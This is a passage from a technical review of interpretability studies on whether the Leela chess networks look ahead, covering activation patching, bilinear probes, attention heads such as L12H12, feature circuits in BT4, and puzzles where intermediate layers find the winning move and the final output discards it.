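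The piece heads also have simpler uses. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that most heads in a later Leela network follow the moves of particular pieces. One head in layer 10 normally picks out the enemy pieces that can move to a given square. But in one position it connects f6 to a black knight on d4, which cannot move there. Lc0's explanation is that f6 already holds information that a black knight and a black bishop can reach it, and that the head then attends to any black knight or bishop a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The knight on d4 is on the same diagonal as f6, so it meets both conditions. If this is right, a head that seems to apply the rules of movement instead uses a rule heuristic that fails to distinguish two pieces, much as L1N421 in Othello-GPT treats a capture as given without checking it.

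A head's role can also change during a game. Monroe and colleagues describe a head in Leela-CF where the part of the attention that depends on the board's geometry follows many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes work by Litman in which a single head helps to suppress "aimless" knight moves in Maia-3, a related family of networks trained to predict human moves. Labelling a head a "knight head" is therefore not much evidence of look-ahead by itself. The evidence comes from what happened when Jenner and colleagues blocked one particular square.

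### Reading the third move

The patching results show that the third move's target square holds important information but not whether that information identifies the move. To find out, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with the same structure as the attention scores in L12H12. It starts from the first move's target, $t_1$, and scores each of the 64 squares as a possible target for the third move, $t_3$:

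$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation on square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce each activation from 768 numbers to 32, and $c$ is a learned bias. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is bilinear, meaning its score is linear in each square's activation when the other is held fixed, so it can detect whether two squares belong together in a line of play. A linear probe on one square could not do this. A second probe of the same form starts from $t_3$ and predicts the square the piece comes from.

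The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues selected 23,601 solved puzzles by the same criteria and got up to 90% accuracy. They also found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

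Accuracy this high is possible only because the filters removed most of the uncertainty, leaving positions where the reply is predictable, only one third move wins, and Leela plays that move when it reaches that point. The random network is also a fairly weak baseline. A useful comparison would be how well simple facts about the present position, such as which squares would allow a check near the king, predict the third move, similar to Garg's estimate of how much of an Othello board one can guess without flips. But accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer, which suggests that Leela computes much of what the probe decodes instead of receiving it in the input.

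### Look-ahead or memorised tactics

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' announcement of their results argued that Leela may only have learned "multi-move patterns". The thread, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, uses the knight puzzle to explain the idea. A network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

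Such a network would need information about h4 to check its pattern, so patching h4 would damage its output even if it never followed the moves in order. The commenter concludes that these methods cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they detect the information but not how the network produced it. On this view, the two kinds of network would generalise differently. If no training game had shown a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a pattern matcher would miss the defence, while a network that went through the moves could find it by combining what it had learned about bishops and checks in other positions.

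Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for its mirror image, for any piece that lands on g6, for rook mates along any file, or for blocked attacks in general. Each step makes the mechanism less like a memorised pattern and more like an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the attention heads seem to do the same job in many different positions.

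The patching result is the easiest to explain with patterns. L12H12 is harder, because the same head connects different pairs of squares in different puzzles, so Leela can't be using an entirely separate detector for each arrangement of pieces. The probe result is harder still, because one pair of matrices can find the square where the third move lands in thousands of positions outside the probe's training data. A list of conditions such as "h4 is free and unguarded" would not need to mark h4 as that square. A library of patterns could still produce this result if each pattern included its follow-up move and stored it in a common format. That would still count as look-ahead in Jenner and colleagues' sense. The commenter uses the term more strictly, for a general procedure that predicts moves and evaluates the resulting positions, and none of the three experiments shows that Leela does this.

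The commenter proposed training a network to predict both good moves and forced mates, but leaving one tactic out of the forced-mate examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves should still recognise mates that use this tactic, while a pattern matcher should miss them. Jenner expected the network to recognise them if the missing tactic was very narrow. Jenner was much less sure about a broader group of mates, but thought success plausible if the two predictions shared most of their computation. Jenner was therefore more interested in how broad a group the network could handle than in its accuracy on any one tactic.

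### When the move is right but the evaluation is not

In September 2024, the commenter published a related test in *Evidence against learned search*. If Leela chooses the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate, its value head should also predict a win. The test used composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and so should expose poor generalisation. The commenter started with 193,704 problems from a German collection, removed those with unusual rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept 1,895 with only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates by White in fewer than ten turns.

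Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its evaluations did not fit the idea that it had found the mates:

- It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although a longer line should be harder to calculate.
- In the mates it solved, its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40%, whatever the length of the mate. In those it missed, the estimate was about 30%.
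- When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

The result for short mates is the strongest evidence against the claim that Leela looks ahead. A mate in two turns takes only three moves, as in the knight puzzle, so Leela's estimated chance of winning should be close to 100% if it looks ahead to the end of the line. The longer mates are less relevant because Jenner and colleagues tested only the third move and did not claim that Leela can calculate a mate in eight turns.

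Jenner replied that many of these problems are too hard for Leela and that it often finds the first move by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. The author counted a problem as solved if the first move was right, whereas Jenner and colleagues also required Leela to find the later moves and the small network to miss them. The author had considered using a weaker network as a filter but expected critics to object that this would select positions that are hard for transformers. Jenner and colleagues' interventions affected the value head, which is some evidence that Leela's evaluation depends on the future move in their puzzles. A direct test would compare the value head's estimates on their puzzles with those on the composed problems.

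The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Evidence against learned search* accepts that Leela may occasionally use look-ahead alongside pattern recognition, but argues that the results rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its strength. Jenner considers "ruled out" too strong for such specialised problems, but finds it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

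### Sacrifices and the missing reply

In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. This happens in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The small network probably has particular trouble with sacrifices, so the filter keeps many puzzles that contain them.

All the main effects are stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%, where most of them keep the same general pattern. L12H12 is the exception. In that 17%, removing the single connection between the third and first targets does less damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections, and patching the whole head also has a much smaller effect. The best evidence for a specific pathway therefore comes from positions where a player gives up a piece on one square and follows up on another. L12H12 may be specialised for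 checking whether a sacrifice works, which would be useful and fairly general but much narrower than looking ahead in any position.

It is also odd that the squares of the second move seem to matter so little. In the knight puzzle, the rook gives check from h4 only because Black's pawn has left h7, so calculating the line has to include Black's reply. The shared target square does not explain the result, because patching the second target has no effect comparable to patching the first even when the targets differ. In L12H12, the connection from the third target to the second matters even less than the connection from the third to the first.

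Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that Leela needs little computation to find it, which the third filter makes likely. Or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse, in which case a measure based on the first move's probability would not detect the removal. They also noticed a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but did not investigate it enough to include it in the paper. Until someone finds where Leela represents the reply, a stored link between a sacrifice and its follow-up remains a serious alternative to calculating all three moves.

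### No account of the algorithm yet

Jenner and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithms Leela uses well. They know some of the squares and heads involved, but not how Leela chooses h4 from all the squares where a third move could land. They can only partly explain even the attention weight from h4 to g6. A module called smolgen adds scores based on the whole board before Leela computes its attention weights, and the researchers did not study its effect.

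They originally planned to probe for future boards, as others had done for the present board in Othello, but found it hard to decide what to look for. Leela might represent only the most likely future position, several positions with their probabilities, or a separate position for each possible move, and a linear probe can fail if its labels do not match the network's format. They looked for future moves instead, so their results give no evidence that Leela represents the board as it would stand after the pawn takes on g6.

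They also followed only the correct line, and only as far as its third move, whereas *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports effects from the fifth and seventh moves and from alternative lines.

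## How far Leela looks ahead and how many lines it weighs

Jenner and colleagues' results do not show whether Leela represents moves beyond the third, whether it represents lines it does not play, or how it combines future moves with simpler facts, such as whether a piece is protected. These questions matter to the dispute over memorised tactics because a stored link between a sacrifice and its follow-up could explain why Leela represents the third move, but a network would need many more such links to cover five-move lines or to support two rival moves at once.

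### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz applied Jenner and colleagues' methods to the same network. Cruz reused their puzzles for lines of three and five moves and collected about 2,200 new ones for lines of seven. Seven-move puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be easy to predict. Leela still had to find only the first three moves, so some of these lines may contain later moves that Leela would miss even if it reached the position.

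Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares the moves land on. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the knight puzzle, the knight goes to g6, the pawn captures it there and the rook goes to h4, so the label is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. The labels don't include the squares that pieces move from, because patching those had almost no effect.

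The importance of a future move depends heavily on this pattern:

| Last three moves of the line | Three-move label | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 122 | 11233 | weak |

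The order is the same for the third and fifth moves but holds only partly for the seventh, where the effects are small. One possible reason for the weak effect in the last row is that capturing a piece that has just moved is often obvious, so Leela may need little advance information about it.

Probe results on depth are similar. In puzzles labelled 1123456, probe accuracy falls with each later move by the player, and for the seventh move it is only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. There is therefore good evidence that Leela represents a fifth move in some kinds of position, but only slight evidence that it represents a seventh.

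The probes also find the opponent's moves, which seemed to matter little in Jenner and colleagues' experiments. In 12345 puzzles, the probes locate the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, although the fourth is harder to find than the fifth. Patching the squares of these moves still has no sizeable effect in any group of puzzles. Leela seems to encode the opponent's replies, but nobody has shown how it uses this information.

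Head L12H12 links the third move to the first in many three-move puzzles. In five-move 11223 puzzles, it also carries information from the fifth move's target to the targets of both the third and the first. Cruz infers that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever that pattern occurs in the line, though two groups, 12334 and 12344, do not fit this explanation. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more important in five-move lines that do not end in checkmate.

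This reuse suggests a mechanism more general than a separate rule for each turn. But a head could respond to "a capture here, then a strong move there" without representing which turn comes first. A conventional tree search passes results back one turn at a time, from the fifth move to the third and then to the first. L12H12 cannot do both steps in sequence because all of its connections act at once. L13H3, a head in the next layer, links the third move to the first in some of the same puzzles, so Leela could relay the result through the two heads. Cruz's ablations do not test this relay because they disable only one head at a time.

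### Two lines at once

To look for rival lines, Cruz needed positions where Leela divides its probability between two first moves. The main conditions were:

- Leela gives each of the two moves at least 30%.
- After either move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and then one third move at least 70%.
- One of the lines is the principal variation, and it does not end in mate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

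Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. For patching, Cruz also required altered positions in which both lines were still playable.

In positions with two candidate lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and the reverse was also true. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect, so Leela's preference for B's first move depends partly on where B's third move would land. Attention head L12H12 links the third move to the first within each line, with little sign of connections between the lines.

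Cruz concludes that Leela considers several sequences of moves. The results do show that it represents a follow-up to a move it may not play, but the rise in A's probability is not separate evidence that it compares the lines. If the two first moves share nearly all the probability and have logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, then

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx \ell_A - \ell_B .$$

Lowering B's logit by some amount raises A's log odds by the same amount, even if nothing about A has changed. The only comparison between them might be the conversion of logits into probabilities, which always happens in the output layer.

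This is search only in the weak sense of look-ahead that compares more than one line. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Nobody has shown that Leela evaluates the positions at the ends of its two lines, or that it weighs different replies by the opponent. Cruz's samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per reported group. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities. Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

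A few positions that Cruz built by hand suggest that any such search is unreliable. In each, two different first moves force mate on the third move, unlike in Lichess puzzles, which have only one winning first move. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in simple cases, and attention head L12H12 connected squares from one line to squares from the other.

### Replacing layers with nameable features

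In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin, Zhenyu Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to name the information that a Leela network uses and follow it through all the layers. They studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 numbers per square. (Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who studied Othello-GPT, are a different group.)

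They trained a transcoder for each MLP, with 16,384 features of which only 30 are active on any square. For attention they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces the heads of a layer with 16,384 much simpler ones. Each simple head reads one number from every square and adds up the results. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from square $i$ to square $j$, and $w$ is the direction the head reads, its activation on square $i$ is

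$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w^{\top} x_j).$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one sending square, so researchers can see where the information came from. Again, only 30 of these features are active per square.

Rui Lin and colleagues named features by looking at the positions that activate them most, then checked some of the names against explicit rules. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. A feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along a row was right 99.3% of the time when active but covered only 23.8% of such squares. Names for tactical features were less exact. For example, a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate was right 64.5% of the time when active.

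To build the pathway for a move $m$, the researchers remove one active feature $f$ at a time and measure the change in the move's probability:

$$\text{Eff}(f,m) = P(m \mid h - a_f w_f) - P(m \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at that layer, $a_f$ is the feature's activation and $w_f$ is the direction it writes. They keep the features with the largest effects (200 in their case study). They then remove each of these again and record how much the activations of later features change. They draw an arrow from one feature to a later one if the change exceeds a tenth of the later feature's activation. The resulting graph runs from facts about the board to the move.

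The interventions take place in BT4 itself, so the measured effects on its output are real. But the replacements are imperfect. In some modules they explain little more than 60% of the variance, and a pathway cannot include anything the replacements miss.

### A mate that depends on the wrong pawn

In the main case study, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen on h3 (Qxh7+). A bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7. But BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gives a higher probability to fxg7+, a pawn capture with check, and almost as much to a queen capture on d7.

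Part of the pathway for Qxh7+ makes chess sense. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop controls h7. When the researchers cut these features' connections from d3 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the features' normal contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal instead of removing it and may put the network in an unnatural state. The researchers also copied the activation of the feature for the enemy rook's defence from g7 to h7. The mate's probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if the network now represented the h7 pawn as defended.

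The strangest part concerns White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. The table gives the probabilities with the pawn, without it, and with the pawn but without the early feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position (%) | No pawn on g2 (%) | Pawn feature removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+, checkmate | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| fxg7+ | 35.8 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Qxd7 | 26.1 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

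Removing the pawn raises the mate's logit by 1.55 and lowers the logits of its two rival moves by 4.55 and 3.37. The rivals' drop alone would raise the mate's probability to about 73%, so much of the improvement comes from BT4 scoring the other moves lower.

Rui Lin and colleagues attribute the original mistake to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn's feature weakens a later feature that tends to be stronger when a queen facing an exchange is protected. On their account, BT4 then represents the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. This does not explain why the probability of Qxd7, which also moves the queen, falls almost to zero. When they steered the exchange feature directly, the probability of the mating move rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 63 when the pawn was gone. They also suggest that fxg7+ looks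 riskier without the pawn, but the corresponding intervention lowered its probability by only about 3 points. The experiments show that the pawn affects the choice of move, but most of the mechanism remains unexplained.

This pawn would not affect a procedure that checked each move for mate. In this position, a simple defensive feature outweighs a mate in one, which requires no look-ahead beyond White's own move. Such failures are rare. On Lichess puzzles, BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five.

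This decline is expected if BT4 has to look further ahead for longer mates, but longer mates may also be harder to recognise as patterns. In contrast, Leela solved the longer mates more often on the composed problems in *Evidence against learned search*. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers can override the winning move, so a missed mate does not always mean that the model failed to look ahead.

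Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained the same BT4 network further by having it play itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%, and played about as well as before or slightly better. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play. A network can therefore get better at the kind of puzzle used to study look-ahead while playing worse overall.

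### Separate pathways for rival moves

Rui Lin and colleagues also asked whether BT4 computes its two most probable moves with the same features. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

The last column converts each overlap into the approximate number of shared features out of 100.

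| Positions | Overlap (%) | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05 | 13 |
| Confident: top two differ by at least 80 points | 1.63 | 3 |
| Confused: top two differ by at most 20 points | 8.39 | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7 | 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17 | less than 1 |

Removing a feature also affects later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other, with average effects of 67.1% and 1.8% in confident positions. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning, in which BT4 evaluates candidate moves side by side using mostly different features.

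The figure for confident positions should be treated with some caution, because if the top two moves differ by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%. Rui Lin and colleagues focus on moves above 25% because the pathways for less likely moves are noisier, and noise would reduce the overlap.

A network could evaluate moves in parallel with or without look-ahead. If it scored each move from a separate set of facts about the current position, such as what the move captures and whether the new square is protected, its pathways would still have little overlap. Some separation also follows from the output layer, which reads each move from its own source and target squares. But each pathway could also include future moves, as the two lines in Cruz's puzzles seem to do.

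The evidence that BT4 represents future moves comes from individual pathways. One example involves the same tactic as Jenner and colleagues' knight puzzle. The pathway for the sacrifice includes the defence of g6 by Black's pawn and a group of features on h4 for the rook's attack. A Lorsa feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6. This is similar to the mechanism in Jenner and colleagues' work, but was found with a different method in a newer network, and only in one example.

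In a harder position, BT4 gives a 42.7% probability to the correct move, a knight sacrifice on e5. Its pathway combines a future queen check on f7 with more general benefits, such as an open file for a rook and room to develop a bishop. The researchers also see signs of a likely reply by Black's queen. Here, a possible future move is one consideration among several, and BT4 does not seem to work out the whole line before choosing.

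### Skill and the depth of the network

If stronger play required longer calculation, it might also use more of a network's layers. The Maia-3 networks of Monroe and colleagues, which predict human moves, make it possible to vary skill without changing any weights. Each network receives both players' ratings along with the board. It turns a rating $k$ into a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

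$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), David Litman studied a version with eight layers and 23 million parameters. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the logit of a chosen move. The average depth of the computation is $\sum_l l\,M_l / \sum_l M_l$, where $M_l$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $l$.

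The main test used forks that attack the king and queen. For all four kinds of piece tested, the average depth rose with every increase in rating. The table gives the total rise, in layers, between ratings of 700 and 2500. It also includes the network's top-ranked move other than the fork and its top-ranked blunder, a move that leaves a piece free to take.

| Piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
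|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Blunders become less likely as the rating rises, but the computation behind them also moves deeper, so growing confidence in a good move cannot explain the whole effect. More than half of the shift for knight forks occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100.

Higher skill seems to add specialised checks for forks to a cruder early one. One head in the third layer contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads to knight forks grow four- to eightfold as the rating rises. At a rating of 2500, these two account for 30% of the total effect of all heads on knight forks. One of them follows the knight's pattern of movement and seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them.

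These extra layers do not correspond to extra moves of look-ahead. Litman compared the solutions of Lichess puzzles with the network's best alternatives and found similar additional shifts for mates in one, two and three (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers). For sacrifices, where the evidence of look-ahead in Leela is strongest, the additional shift was close to zero. Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they improve, but the Maia-3 results are about where the network computes a move and are not direct evidence of planning.

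### Planning in recurrent Sokoban networks

Researchers have traced a planning procedure in more detail in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. These recurrent networks apply the same layers several times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read where the agent would later push each box. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when they were blocked. Editing the routes made the agent follow a longer path that it would normally avoid. In the network that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied, a probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found much of the mechanism in the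 weights. Some weights extend a route by a square or so at a time, and others suppress the weaker of two competing routes. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which leaves room for an alternative.

Recurrence lets the Sokoban network repeatedly apply one rule for extending a route to its own output, as time allows. Six extra computation steps before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, and the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, apparently because this gives it more time to improve its plan. Strengthening the weights that extend routes even let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. Leela's layers all have different weights, so within a single pass it cannot run a layer again on that layer's own output or spend more computation on a hard position. Bush and colleagues also report evidence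 of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence is not essential. But a network that runs once has to fit every step of a plan into a fixed number of layers, and it needs a copy of a rule in several layers to apply that rule at several successive steps.

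## When Leela finds the right move and discards it

The look-ahead tests described so far mostly used puzzles that Leela solves. When a network fails a puzzle, it may have missed the winning line, or it may have found it and then chosen another move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reported that intermediate layers often rank the right move first in puzzles that the full network gets wrong. The current version of their paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead finds these moves and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides them.

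### Reading a move from every layer

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, had already used a technique similar to the logit lens on Leela Zero, a Go network. The logit lens is easy to apply to most recent language models because nothing rescales their residual stream between layers. Leela, however, normalises the stream twice in every layer:

$$h' = \text{LN}(\alpha h + \text{Attention}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \text{LN}(\alpha h' + \text{MLP}(h')).$$

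LN subtracts the average of the 768 numbers for a square, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each number by a learned scale. The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.34. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, an activation taken after layer 5 has not gone through 18 of these normalization steps, so the output layer would receive it in the wrong format.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the activation through the remaining layers with the attention and MLP outputs set to zero, which leaves only the normalisation. They also remove the constants that normalisation adds, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The output layer then takes all 64 squares as input and gives a probability for each legal move.

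This method has no trained parameters. Other versions of the lens learn a correction that makes each layer's prediction resemble the final one, which would hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. However, the output layer may decode early activations incorrectly, so a poor move at layer 3 does not prove that layer 3 lacks the information for a better one.

### Strength by depth

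Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the policies read from the input and from each layer, always playing the most probable move. They also ran each policy as a bot on Lichess. The table gives some of the ratings:

| Policy read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
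| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

Tournament strength rises at every layer, but unevenly. Layers 6 to 11 add a total of 124 Elo points, while the last three layers add 1,151. The last layer alone adds 598, and a player with that advantage is expected to score about 97% under the usual Elo formula. The sharp rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that links the third move of a line to the first.

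Steady improvement could mean that each layer becomes more confident in the same few moves. To test this, the researchers compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking in 10,000 positions from computer games. They used Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The median is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. In GPT-2 language models it rises almost linearly. The spread of Leela's probabilities, by contrast, changes little with depth, so later layers mostly reorder the moves instead of sharpening an existing preference.

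Even in a puzzle that Leela solves, the probability it gives the solution can fall before it rises again. In Jenner and colleagues' knight puzzle, the middle layers favour moving the rook to c4, which attacks the black queen. The winning knight move to g6 first leads after layer 9, with a probability of 14.7%. It reaches 53.1% after layer 12, falls to 33.2% after layer 13 and ends at 70.7%.

### Forgotten puzzles

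In a forgotten puzzle, the right first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess collection using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela had to find only the solver's later moves, not the first. The small network had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%.

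There were 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, or about 37 forgotten for every 100 solved. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks of various sizes and ages.

Most of these puzzles require taking a risk. In 87.3% of them, the solver's material balance is at some point worse than at the start, which the researchers count as a sacrifice. In 98.3%, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

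In the main example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen (Qxf1+). The table shows how the probabilities of four queen moves change. The last column is the value head's estimate of Black's winning chances after each move.

| Move | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 11 (%) | Layer 12 (%) | Layer 13 (%) | Output (%) | Win estimate after the move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+, the solution | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 | 99.8 |
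| Qxh2+, a losing capture | 23.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qc8, a quiet move | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 2.4 | 37.0 | 0.3 |
| Qd7, a quiet move | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.2 |

Leela retreats the queen and loses, although its value head would rate the position after the correct move as winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head likewise rates the position after the solution higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

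Some cases are less extreme. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate loses first place to a pawn move by 36.0% to 36.1%. In another, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88.0% after layer 10 to 12.1%, but the two moves that replace it lead to roughly equal positions.

"Forgotten" moves include some that lost first place long before the last layer. The right move still ranks first after layer 13 in only 43.7% of the puzzles, so the last layer directly causes fewer than half of the reversals.

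### Whether look-ahead still operates

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments from the original look-ahead study on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again had unusually large effects on the squares where the first and third moves land. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching the third move's target square lowered the right move's log odds by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use for this test.

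Removing one connection in L12H12, from the third move's target square to the first move's, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6%, this had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. The probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may be because those positions are harder to predict.

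These results show that information about the third move affects the first move's probability, but not that look-ahead had put the right move in first place. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. They cut connections in the attention heads and read the policy at that layer. L13H3 is another head that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had linked to future moves.

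| Connections removed | Right move loses first place (%) | Log odds fall by more than 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Third target to first target in L12H12 | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| All other connections in L12H12 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Third target to first target in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Strongest other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5 | 1.7 |

The two heads seem to compensate for each other, since removing both connections does more damage than removing one. Sandmann and colleagues treat these percentages as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. But whether the right move ranks first is a fragile measure here, because its median probability was only 39% and a small change could push it out of first place.

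### Lucky guesses in the early layers

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right move leads after even one of the 14 earlier layers, so a weak policy has many chances to be right by accident. In the main example, four queen captures share 98% of the probability after layer 0, and three of them lose. This looks like a crude preference for captures that happens to favour the winning one. L12H12 operates later, so it cannot have caused this early success.

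Layer 12 provides better evidence of calculation in this puzzle. The solution's probability rises from 60% to 88% there, while the probability of the losing capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%. Removing the one connection in L12H12 also lowers the solution's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

It is unclear how many intermediate solutions come from look-ahead. The right move led after layer 13 in 3,781 forgotten puzzles, including those without evidence of look-ahead. When the researchers removed the connections in both heads, the right move lost its lead in 32.2% of these puzzles, or about 1,200, compared with 8.4% when they removed other connections. There is therefore direct evidence that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead in about 14% of all forgotten puzzles. The true share could be much larger, but some of the remaining solutions are probably guesses.

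A useful control would be to count how often the late layers discard forcing moves that lose. Leela's early layers favour captures and checks, many of which should be rejected. If the late layers reject winning and losing sacrifices at similar rates, they make little use of the results of look-ahead. If they reject losing sacrifices far more often, they usually filter moves correctly, and the forgotten puzzles are exceptions.

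The value head's estimates are another reason to doubt that Leela has worked out that these lines win. On forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the winning chances is 21.6% before the solution and 75.6% after it. On solved puzzles, the average before the solution is 63.0%, higher than the roughly 40% on the composed chess problems that critics used as evidence against look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates by comparing the value head with Leela's own policy. If $V(s)$ is the estimate for position $s$ and $\pi(m)$ the probability of move $m$, the two are consistent when

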